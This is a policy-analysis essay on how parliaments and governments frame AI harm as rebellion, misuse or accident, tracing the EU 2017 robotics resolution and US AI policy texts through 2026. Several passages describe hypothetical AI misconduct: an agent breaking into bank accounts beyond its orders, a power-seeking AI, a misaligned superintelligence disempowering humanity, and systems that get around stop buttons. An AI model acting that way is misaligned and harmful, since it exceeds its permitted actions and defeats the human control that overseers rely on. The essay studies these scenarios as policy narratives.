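# AI failure stories in official policy documents, and the risks they leave out

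## What is an AI failure story, and where do policy documents tell one?

An AI failure story is an official document's account of how artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm, including what goes wrong, who or what causes it, and what would prevent it. Parliaments, governments and international bodies have published many such accounts since about 2016, mostly in the pages where they explain why they are acting. Three stories recur. In the creature-rebellion story, an AI with its own aims acts against its makers. In the tool-misuse story, the AI works as built and a person uses it to do harm. In the systemic-accident story, faults or interactions in a complex system cause harm that nobody intended.

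Each story points to a different party for the law to restrain: the machine itself, the person using it, or the organisations that build and run it. Legislators may not write the rules that their story suggests, and nobody can test whether they do until the stories have definitions precise enough for two readers to agree on them.

### The documents and their legal force

A statute is a law whose operative provisions create duties, rights, bans or penalties that courts enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute that opens with 180 recitals, which are numbered statements of the legislator's reasons. According to *Recitals*, an online guide to the act, these impose no obligations, but courts and regulators turn to them when an article's wording is ambiguous. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 1998 that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the provisions of the act it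 introduces. Treaties open with a preamble that serves a similar purpose, and many US statutes open with a list of legislative "findings".

A parliamentary resolution records a chamber's position. The European Parliament has no general power to propose EU laws, so it uses resolutions to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose them. The Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. These resolutions have recitals too, each beginning with "whereas", and members can write them more freely than a statute's recitals because no court will have to apply the resolution.

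Governments publish white papers to set out what they are considering and to invite comment, as the European Commission did for AI in February 2020. A summit declaration, such as the one that 28 countries and the EU agreed to at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, is a political promise between governments, without the binding force of a treaty.

National AI strategies are the most numerous of these documents and the hardest to classify. A strategy sets out a government's aims, spending and plans for AI, usually without legal force. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, call the genre a hybrid of policy and discourse, since the same text describes a future and commits money to it. Officials who draft strategies describe them similarly. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026),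 one adviser said the purpose included "something like a political mandate for action" and described dossiers and videos that carried the message to the wider public.

Failure stories tend to appear in text with the least legal force. The articles of a statute seldom include the reasons for their rules, so a reader who wants to know what the legislators feared has to look in the recitals, or in earlier resolutions and strategies.

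### Causal stories

Political scientists use the word "framing" for selecting some aspects of a situation over others, which steers an audience towards one view of the problem and its solution. The political scientist Deborah Stone applied this idea to causes in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022). Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a public problem only when people stop attributing it to accident or fate and start to see it as something human action caused and could correct. People who want a government to act and people who want to be left alone therefore tell different stories about who caused the harm.

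Stone sorted these stories by four kinds of cause, based on whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. The examples below come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration.

| Kind of cause | Did someone guide the action? | Did someone intend the result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | Cigarette makers sell tobacco after receiving evidence that it is harmful |
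| Inadvertent | Yes | No | A US school law of 2001 aims to close achievement gaps and leads schools to teach to the test |
| Mechanical | No | Yes | An official applies a policy to the letter, without using discretion |
| Accidental | No | No | A hurricane or a flood destroys homes |

Mechanical causes matter most for machines. Somebody wants the result, but the thing or person that produces it is only carrying out that will. Stone had in mind "things that have no will of their own", which people design, program or train to produce certain effects. The textbook also counts machine faults as mechanical causes. In 2018 Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. The same incident could have been described as carelessness, and the choice of story determined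 whether people asked about the staff or the software.

The kind of cause blamed for a problem can also change over time. *Measles, Media and Memory* shows this in US newspaper coverage of measles. Soon after the vaccine arrived, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature. Later they blamed inadvertent causes: people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who did not foresee the effect of budget cuts. In the final phase they blamed individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associated stories of intentional cause with conservatives. But vaccination policy grew more liberal over the same years, with a larger federal role, so it isn't safe to assume that rules follow from stories.

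The tool-misuse story fits Stone's scheme easily. A person guides the action and intends the harm, so the cause is intentional. The AI is the mechanical part that carries out that intention.

In the systemic-accident story, the cause is usually inadvertent, meaning that engineers and managers made deliberate choices but did not want the results. A government that calls the harm unforeseeable moves it towards the accidental row, where nobody owes anyone anything. Stone doubted that complex-system explanations work well in politics, because they identify no single party to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. Officials who tell this story have to choose who will carry the duties, and they cannot make that choice from the story alone.

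Creature rebellion fits Stone's scheme badly. Stone classed machines that run out of control as accidental causes, alongside earthquakes, because in the scheme only people guide actions. In a true rebellion, the AI would both guide the action and intend the result, so the cause would be intentional, but no court could fine or imprison the culprit. Goal misspecification, where an AI faithfully pursues an objective that its designers wrote wrongly, falls somewhere between the mechanical and inadvertent rows, and none of the three stories describes it well.

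### The three stories defined

Four features separate the stories: the cause, the party blamed, the remedy that the story suggests, and the wording that typically signals it.

| Story | Cause | Party blamed | Remedy suggested | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature-rebellion | The AI pursues aims of its own against its makers | The AI, and behind it the makers who lost command of it | Off switches, limits on autonomy, bans on building certain systems | AI is the subject of active verbs: it surpasses, escapes, takes over |
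| Tool-misuse | A person chooses to do harm and the AI works as built | The user | Bans on particular uses, criminal penalties, controls on access | "misuse", "malicious actors", "tools" |
| Systemic-accident | Faults or interactions that nobody intended | The developer, or the organisation that put the system into use | Testing, data quality, documentation, human oversight, incident reports | "bias", "errors", "robustness", often with no person in the sentence |

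Official texts contain a short example of each. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics names "Frankenstein's Monster" in its opening recital, a direct reference to creature rebellion. Recital 28 of the AI Act describes AI as able to provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", and the word "tools" implies that the intention belongs to the people who use them. For the systemic accident, Bucher and colleagues quote the Belgian strategy on recruitment software "favouring men for technical jobs", where the software excludes women because of bias within it, without anyone intending that result.

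Vocabulary can suggest that a passage tells a failure story, but it isn't enough to establish that. The Czech strategy mentions that the Czech writer Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920. In Čapek's play the robots rise up and destroy humanity, but the Czech government cites the word with national pride, and the passage describes no failure. Bucher and colleagues read it as an appeal to cultural identity. In a 2018 speech that launched France's AI strategy, President Emmanuel Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology is "no longer an instrument of freedom, but a form of control authority". Technology is the grammatical subject, as it would be in a rebellion story. But in Orwell's novel the state watches people through the screens, so the passage is closer to tool misuse.

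### A rule for coding a passage

Coding a passage means assigning it to one of the stories by a fixed procedure, so that different readers reach the same answer. Each passage is a sentence or short paragraph that describes one harm. The coder relies only on the passage's wording, even if an engineer might name a different cause.

1. Does the passage describe harm that AI causes? If it describes only benefits, or a country's fear of falling behind its rivals, leave it uncoded.
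2. Does a person in the passage want the harm, or order the harmful act? If so, code it as tool misuse.
3. If there is no such person, does the AI have aims of its own, or turn against those who made it? If so, code it as creature rebellion.
4. Code any remaining harm as a systemic accident.

When a passage describes a chain of causes, the coder gives each link its own code. If a count allows only one label per passage, the coder uses the label for the link that the drafters propose to fix. If they propose nothing, the coder uses the label for the link at which someone or something chose the harmful means.

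Suppose a strategy paper describes a criminal who tells an autonomous agent, an AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to empty one company's bank account. The agent does so, then breaks into the accounts of the bank's other customers without being told to. The first link in this story, the criminal's order, is tool misuse. The code for the second link, the additional break-ins, depends on how the paper explains them. It is creature rebellion if the paper says the agent sought money for purposes of its own, and a systemic accident if the paper says the developer had set no limits on what the agent could reach. The passage as a whole gets a single label, which depends on what the paper proposes. A proposal for longer prison sentences would make it tool misuse, and a proposal for mandatory testing would make it a systemic accident. If the paper proposes nothing, the passage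 takes the second link's label, because the agent picked the additional victims.

Some experimental evidence supports giving such weight to the choice of means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people in the UK and the US to read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first, a user orders the AI to make money by hacking, setting both the goal and the means. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI develops a desire for power and chooses both the goal and the means. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses.

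When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user an average rating of 82 and the AI 62. When the AI had chosen the means, the ratings reversed, to 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. The user's average blame rating also fell, from 87 to 50. The power-seeking version changed almost nothing further, with 48 for the user and 78 for the AI. People in this experiment reacted strongly to who chose the harmful act and hardly at all to whether the AI had its own aims. The rule therefore requires coders to consider aims explicitly, because a coder who relied on intuitions about blame would confuse an AI pursuing its own aims with one that used criminal means to reach a goal its user had set.

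In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be a strong cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI did not change. An official account of misuse that never mentions the developer may therefore lead readers to blame the user more than they otherwise would. The participants were lay people reading about one invented crime, so the results show how a passage is likely to affect readers, but not what its drafters meant.

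### What scholars have found by reading strategies as narratives

Scholars had been reading national strategies as stories for some years, but they seldom focused on failure. Bareis and Katzenbach collected 14 documents that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany had issued as AI strategy, nearly all of them from 2017 to 2020. The documents include a Chinese development plan, a report on a White House summit, a US executive order and Macron's speech. The researchers read every text closely, grouped the themes they found, and worked out how the themes fitted together into one argument.

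The argument was much the same in all four countries. AI is arriving whatever anyone does, either as a break with all earlier history or as the next industrial revolution. Nations compete over it, so a country that hesitates will lose prosperity and security. Its effects are uncertain, so leadership is needed, which the government offers to provide. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, since a force that nobody can stop leaves little for a leader to decide. They also explain that the inconsistency is useful, because a frightening future, such as an arms race or the loss of billions of jobs, casts national leaders as the people who can prevent the worst.

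The four countries differed on the kind of society AI was supposed to bring about. German drafters wrote about manufacturing and ethical principles, and the French about humanist progress in health and transport. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to industry. The Chinese State Council presented AI in its plan as a means of monitoring society and keeping it stable. Under the coding rule above, a French warning about surveillance would count as a failure story, but the Chinese passages on early-warning systems would not, because the Council saw monitoring as the benefit.

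Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that strategies help create the futures they describe, because money and reputations become tied to the promises. Their method cannot test that claim, because they interpreted texts from four large powers and did not trace any passage to a later budget or law.

Guenduez and Mettler's *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a much larger study, covering the national AI policies of 33 countries. On their project page, *Analysing AI-policy narratives*, they explain that they used machine learning because they did not want to cut the material down to what a person could read unaided. They used structural topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, treats each set as a topic, and estimates how a topic's prominence varies with features of the document such as its country or date.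 They then interpreted the output by hand as narratives.

*Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence* found six narratives common to these policies, with a prominence that varied between countries and over time. It also found that governments claimed three roles for themselves, as enabler, leader and regulator. Another version of the abstract lists a fourth role, user, which illustrates that people decide what to call the word patterns a computer finds. The three researchers read the overall rhetoric as either playing down the risks of AI or talking up its opportunities. Bucher and colleagues report a further argument from the same study, that governments may repeat one another's narratives to avoid blame, since a minister who follows the common line is harder to criticise than one who invents a new one. One of the three researchers had sat on three committees that were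 drafting strategies, and what that researcher saw there agreed with the argument.

When used to study failure stories, topic modelling has a weakness that adding more countries would not fix. It records which words appear together, but not who did what to whom. It can therefore miss the difference between "Criminals deceive people with AI" and "AI deceives people", which are different stories told in mostly the same words. It is also unlikely to produce a separate topic for a failure that takes up one sentence in a hundred-page strategy.

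Bucher and colleagues come closest to describing how strategies present harm. They analysed 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020, totalling 1,068 pages, and found the same sequence throughout, a fear followed by a hope and then a call to act quickly. The fears include mass unemployment in Finland's strategy and breaches of privacy in that of the Netherlands. The strategies also express a fear of losing what the Czech one calls a "global race for technological dominance", but this is a fear of too little AI, so it falls outside the definition of a failure story. A computer analysis of the tone of each sentence found mostly positive language, though negative sentences recur in most of the documents. Iceland's strategy puts the risks near the front, while the emotional language in Germany's grows stronger towards the end, in the sections on measures and controls. A dictionary of positive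 and negative words can locate a warning but cannot identify who is at fault. The whole sample predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Several of these studies find that governments readily write about AI as something that acts. *Talking AI into Being* describes how the strategies attribute agency to the technology and reduce people to adapting to it. *National Varieties of Artificial Intelligence Discourses*, a study of West European policies, found that they present AI as a benevolent, heroic force that shapes nations. AI is also the actor in the creature-rebellion story, but there it does harm instead of good.

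Failure stories about hostile AI are easy to find outside government. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that warns of human extinction. The institute writes that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and whose aims differ from theirs, would be "motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". None of the fears that Bucher and colleagues quote from the 22 European strategies is comparable.

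## What followed when a parliament opened with Frankenstein?

Unlike those national strategies, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution on robots and liability adopted on 16 February 2017, begins with a monster. It says people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines, "from Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster to the classical myth of Pygmalion", and also mentions the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. The 68 numbered paragraphs that follow deal with matters such as car insurance, drones, the training of surgeons and broadband.

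The majority was large, although records differ on its size. Insurance Journal (2017) and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reported 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's official online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee. In an interview with Weng in *A European perspective on robot law*, Delvaux mentioned having studied Latin, Greek and French literature and not being a scientist, which may explain why a text on civil liability refers to Pygmalion.

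### The opening recital

Recital A alludes to the creature-rebellion story. Frankenstein's creature kills people close to its maker, and Čapek's robots destroy humanity. The Golem, a clay servant, protects the Jews of Prague but runs wild in some versions of the legend. Pygmalion's statue comes to life and marries the sculptor. The recital groups all four as fantasies and mentions no harm, so it gets no code under the coding rule.

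Some members still wanted recital A removed. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), which lists the first 132 changes that members of the legal affairs committee proposed, contains three amendments to the recital. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, moved to delete it, as did three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted it to say that people had fantasised about intelligent machines "as well as feared" them, which would have brought the recital closer to a failure story.

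None of the three amendments came with a written reason, but the liberals' other amendments suggest they wanted the document to be about an industry. Delvaux had written next that humankind stood on the threshold of an era of ever more sophisticated robots and androids. The liberals proposed replacing this with a sentence about AI reducing the marginal cost of goods and services. All three amendments to recital A failed, and Parliament adopted Delvaux's wording unchanged.

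### The warning that Parliament removed

Another recital in the draft did warn of a failure. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wrote that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. If nobody prepared for it, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". This passage is the closest the draft comes to describing a rebellion, though it gives the AI no aims of its own.

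Five amendments addressed this recital. The same three liberals proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed keeping the part about surpassing human intellect and cutting everything about control and survival. Dzhambazki and the Greek member Notis Marias suggested minor wording changes, and Delvaux proposed replacing "a few decades" with a longer and vaguer period. The adopted version, recital P, combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's timescale. It states that AI may surpass human intellect "in the long-term" and mentions no consequences, good or bad.

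Parliament also removed the draft's main accident story, in which Delvaux had listed fallible code, system failure and the hacking of connected robots as causes for concern. It replaced this with a liberal amendment under which developers should build in security and ethics from the start and accept legal liability for the quality of their products. Members therefore kept the references to monsters but removed most of the text explaining what might go wrong.

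Other passages changed between the draft and the final vote as well.

| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Apply to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Apply to the same people, including where robots learn for themselves; self-awareness is gone |
| Autonomous robots as tools | Ordinary liability rules are insufficient, and new ones should make the machine partly or entirely responsible | Ordinary rules may or may not be sufficient |
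| Responsibility for a robot that learns | The more autonomous the robot, the less responsible other parties are | The more autonomous the robot and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer is |
| Legal status | Electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" | Electronic persons "in the long run", responsible for making good damage; rights are gone |
| Where to start | Civil liability, with strict liability as the rule | Civil liability, with the Commission to choose the type |

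Strict liability means that a victim has to prove the damage and its cause but not that anyone was at fault. Parliament reversed the draft's rule on learning robots, under which a robot's autonomy reduced people's liability. In the adopted text, autonomy increases the trainer's liability, and Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human.

In recital AB, members wrote that growing autonomy makes it harder to regard robots as "simple tools" that other people wield. This challenges the tool-misuse story, which depends on a person whose intention the machine carries out. The argument then turns to compensation rather than creature rebellion. When no human decision explains the damage, a court may be unable to identify who should pay.

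### Asimov's laws as a rule for manufacturers

In recital T, Parliament said that Isaac Asimov's laws, the best-known rules in robot fiction, bind the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can write such laws as machine code. The three original laws forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, require it to obey orders that do not conflict with the first law, and require it to protect its own existence if neither of the other laws forbids it. Asimov later placed a "zeroth" law, on harm to humanity, above these. The resolution prints all four in a footnote, which dates the story that introduced the original three to 1943 instead of 1942.

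The reasoning is partly sound. A programmer cannot enter "harm" as an instruction without first deciding what counts as harm, so the duty has to rest with people. But the laws are poor rules for people. The third, for instance, makes no sense as an obligation on a factory.

The legal scholar Nevejans (2016) had already objected to the draft on these grounds in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by the legal affairs committee. Asimov made his laws vague so that he could build plots around them, and he addressed them to robots. Nevejans also objected to the clause about self-awareness, because it treated the prospect of conscious machines as no cause for concern. The committee removed that clause, as two of its members had also proposed, but kept the reference to Asimov's laws.

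### What Parliament asked for

The opening seems to have had little influence on the resolution's requests, which contain only traces of the remedies that the rebellion story suggests, such as off switches, limits on autonomy and bans. Paragraph 3, which was not in the draft, calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", but proposes no way to do so. A model licence for designers in the annex recommends "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives, but the charter that contains the licence is for guidance only.

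The detailed requests concern accidents and their cost. Parliament wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, and a "black box" in each one to record its operations and the logic behind its decisions. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, similar to car insurance, with a fund for victims whom no policy covers. It also asked the Commission to consider a European agency to provide expertise on robotics and AI. Under one option, the register would also link each robot to its fund by a number, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid in and how far liability extended.

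Members' behaviour also suggests that the opening mattered little. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists separate recorded votes on recital AB and three other liability recitals, but none on recital A. Speakers in the plenary debate discussed jobs, liability, data protection and investment, according to *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017). Delvaux's biggest defeat was over employment. The draft had called on governments to consider a basic income and on companies to disclose what they saved in social security contributions by using robots. The majority removed both, and Delvaux complained that colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

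Outside Parliament, three lawyers at the firm Hogan Lovells joked about the literary opening in SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), saying it was hard to tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislator. They argued that Parliament should have started with the rules a robot must meet before it goes on sale, because these would affect companies sooner than rules on who pays afterwards. On the day of the vote, EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) reported that Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, objected to a blanket duty to insure.

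### Should a robot be a person in law?

Parliament's most controversial request was that the Commission explore, among other options, "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run" (paragraph 59(f)). The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

The case in favour is practical and does not depend on robots having minds. Existing rules let a victim claim from a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If a robot learns from its own experience and acts in a way that none of them could foresee, the victim may have nobody to sue. If the robot were an electronic person with money behind it, the victim could always sue it. Similarly, the law treats a company as a person that can own assets and be sued, although it has no feelings.

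Nevejans objected to the comparison with companies, arguing that a company can act only through the human beings who represent it. If humans also represent the electronic person, the law could reach them directly, without creating a legal fiction. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without a will as an actor. The first objection is too hasty, because companies are also legal fictions represented by people, and legislators still find them useful. The second does count against the draft, in which Delvaux had looked for rules to hold the machine itself responsible.

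Nevejans also objects to the consequences of giving robots legal personality. Rights tend to come with it, and the draft had even provided for payments to robots for their services. Nevejans asks whether a robot could then refuse to enter a dangerous area, or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after a patient. Nevejans thinks the change would also revive the fear of artificial beings and blur the line between people and things. The strongest objection is that the purpose is to compensate victims, and compulsory insurance with a back-up fund would do that without creating a new kind of person.

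The roboticist Alan Winfield agreed in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), calling personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He pointed out that the code of conduct annexed to the draft treats humans as the responsible agents, and regretted that headlines about personhood had drawn attention away from the proposed agency and code. Kallas told the plenary that people could not become active and empowered users if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Delvaux responded to the general alarm by saying that robots are not human beings and that nobody intended to treat them as if they were.

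Joanna Bryson and two co-authors raised a further objection in a 2017 article on "synthetic persons", arguing that companies could use them to avoid liability. An electronic person has only the money that others give it, so a manufacturer could contribute a modest sum and leave victims to claim against that. This worry has some basis in the resolution, because paragraph 59(c) would let makers and owners who contribute to a fund "benefit from limited liability".

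In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, urged the Commission in an open letter to reject the idea of legal personality for robots. A Commission expert group on liability concluded in November 2019 that it was unnecessary. Parliament itself abandoned it in October 2020, in a resolution on liability for AI whose annex states that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The rapporteur for that text was Voss, who had proposed the cut to the warning about control four years earlier.

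### From the resolution to the Product Liability Directive

On the eve of the vote, Carlos Moedas, the Commission's research commissioner, told the plenary that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data already covered robots, and that the Commission was reviewing the rules on defective products. The Commission replied formally on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Commission saw no need for an agency and offered a high-level advisory body instead. It would study whether definitions of robots were necessary and continue its review of product liability.

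On 28 September 2022, more than five years after the resolution, the Commission proposed two directives, EU laws that member states must write into their own. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence involving AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, could have presumed that the company's fault had caused what the system did. The proposal did not make insurance compulsory, and the Commission postponed that question to a later review. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October.

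The other proposal became law. The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive on 23 October 2024 to replace rules dating from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

A care robot might learn over several months to lift a patient faster than is safe, and break the patient's arm. Under the 1985 rules, the patient must prove the injury, a defect and the link between them, and the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on sale. Parliament complained in 2017 that these rules were inadequate for machines that learn unpredictably. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, and courts assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. One recital directly addresses Parliament's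 complaint by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

This protection has limits. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover job applicants rejected by biased software, whom the abandoned AI Liability Directive might have helped.

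Parliament's request for liability rules became law in part after almost eight years, mainly through changes to a law the Commission was already reviewing when members voted. The proposals for insurance and electronic personality did not become law. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems include close equivalents of the recorder and the register. All of these proposals concern who pays or how to find out what happened, and a legislator could have justified each of them without mentioning Frankenstein.

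### Robot rights and robot ethics before 2017

Others had brought robot fiction into official business before Delvaux. In December 2006 the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre, which collected ideas about the distant future, published a set of short commissioned papers. One, on the rise of the machines, suggested that robots might one day claim rights. States might then owe them income support and housing, and the robots might have to pay taxes and perhaps do military service. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, the robots in this scenario ask for citizenship and harm nobody. The paper was speculative and led to no legislation.

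South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a robot ethics charter in March 2007. The small group drafting it included a science-fiction writer, and the charter was meant to prevent people from abusing robots as well as robots from harming people. The country also passed an act to promote "intelligent robots". Nevejans sees a cultural difference, in which people in the West inherit a fear of creations that escape control, while East Asian audiences grew up with friendly machines. The evidence is thin, consisting of the Japanese comic Astro Boy and Shinto belief, which Nevejans extends to Korea without further support.

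### Rejecting the myth and keeping control

The official reaction against such stories began well before the European resolution. In September 2010 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds robotics research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities convened a group of experts that included Winfield. The resulting *Principles of Robotics* dismissed Asimov's laws as a fictional device and offered five rules for people instead. The first is that robots are tools, which nobody should design mainly to kill, except for national security. The second is that humans are the responsible agents. The other three are that robots are products and must be safe, that they must not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, and that it must be possible to find out who is legally responsible for each robot.

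Parts of this reached the annex to the 2017 European resolution, which describes "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents" and refers to "robots as products". Although the resolution opens with Frankenstein, the annex's language closely resembles that of the British experts who wanted to get rid of such stories.

The principles settle who is responsible, but they assume that someone is always in control of the machine, as a person is when holding a tool. Recital AB questions that assumption. A court can hold a company liable for a machine that nobody can stop, but making the company pay will not bring the machine under control.

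Nevejans criticized the myth but still took control seriously. The study rejected personhood as science fiction, but it also recommended a system for maintaining control over robots and AI, strict external supervision of research on self-replicating machines, and tight regulation of any attempt to make a robot conscious. Parliament included none of these three recommendations in its resolution.

In March 2017, the French parliamentary office that assesses science and technology published a report whose title called for an AI that is "maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée" (controlled, useful and demystified). Despite this call for control, the first recommendation from its rapporteurs, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, was to avoid heavy legal constraints on research. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee complained that popular culture had left people picturing AI as a humanoid robot,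 with or without murderous intentions. The committee still ended its proposed five-point AI code with the principle that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle limits the power that people choose to give AI, but the committee did not provide for a system that acquires such power without anyone granting it.

The Commission's expert group disagreed most openly. In December 2018, its 52 members published draft ethics guidelines with a short passage on long-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. They noted that the passage was highly controversial among them. The final guidelines of April 2019 still advise readers to keep such concerns in mind, but the examples are in a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The main text covers human oversight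 under the first of its seven requirements, and the accompanying checklist asks developers whether they have provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation.

By 2019, officials had kept the tools of control but dropped most of the reasons for doubting that those tools would work. This was defensible at the time, when AI systems performed narrow tasks and an engineer could usually switch them off easily. But a stop button is useful only if someone notices in time that it is needed and is willing to press it, and if the system cannot get around it. Delvaux's deleted sentence had raised that problem, which became prominent again in official texts only in 2023, as "loss of control".

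## What do governments regulate when they fear the human user?

A stop button doesn't protect against a person who wants the machine to keep running. US federal policy on AI has concentrated on such people since 2021, under presidents of both parties. Six texts, from a commission's report in March 2021 to a presidential memorandum in June 2026, mostly follow the tool-misuse story. They differ in whom they hold responsible and in how much they allow for other kinds of failure.

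### Six American accounts of danger

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their opening letter to the commission's *Final Report*, they wrote that they feared "AI tools will be weapons of first resort in future conflicts". They expected "States, criminals, and terrorists" to launch AI-powered cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into smart weapons. In the executive summary, the commissioners also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, but the coding rule excludes such fears of falling behind.

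President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Biden warned in its first paragraph that "irresponsible use could exacerbate societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". The sentence combines two kinds of failure story. Fraud and disinformation require somebody who wants to deceive, so they are tool misuse. Discrimination and bias usually arise without anyone wanting them, so a coder would mark them as systemic accidents. By attributing all four to "irresponsible use", Biden blames the user, although the fault may lie in the training data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

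That July, the Trump administration opened *America's AI Action Plan* with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance", which expresses another fear of falling behind. A later passage in the introduction, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), warns about misuse. It calls for the government to keep advanced technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", but doesn't say what might cause those risks.

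In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a list of laws it wanted, archived online by AGORA as the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The list begins with the demand that AI services "must take measures to protect children". The harms it mentions include sexual exploitation, deepfake abuse and impersonation scams against the elderly, but it gives no general account of danger. It also mentions self-harm, which does not fit the misuse story well because the user is the victim.

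Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising the industry, then states that advanced AI will "introduce new national security considerations that require coordinated action". It is more specific about culprits, referring to "external threats" and to "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

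Three days later Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is addressed to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its opening section blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". In this account, the potential harm comes from a supplier who could withhold AI.

### From the story to the remedies

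If the danger is a person with a tool, a government can assess how dangerous the tool is, keep it away from certain people, or punish those who misuse it. The six texts contain all three measures in different proportions.

| Text | Testing | Limits on export or access | Action against harmful users or suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI report, 2021 | Better testing of the government's own systems | Controls on chip-making equipment, tighter screening of foreign investors and visas | A round-the-clock centre to counter disinformation |
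| Order 14110, 2023 | Developers report safety tests on powerful models | Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Federal tests for weapons and cyber capability | Location checks on chips, controls on parts for chip-making machines | Enforced DNA screening, standards for detecting faked evidence |
| Framework, March 2026 | Security agencies learn to assess frontier models | Age checks on services that minors are likely to use | More policing of scams, limits on unauthorised digital replicas |
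| Order 14409, June 2026 | Classified tests of cyber capability | Voluntary early access for government and trusted partners | Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | Standard test methods for security agencies | Partnerships to protect models from theft and copying | Contract termination for suppliers who repeatedly defy the policy |

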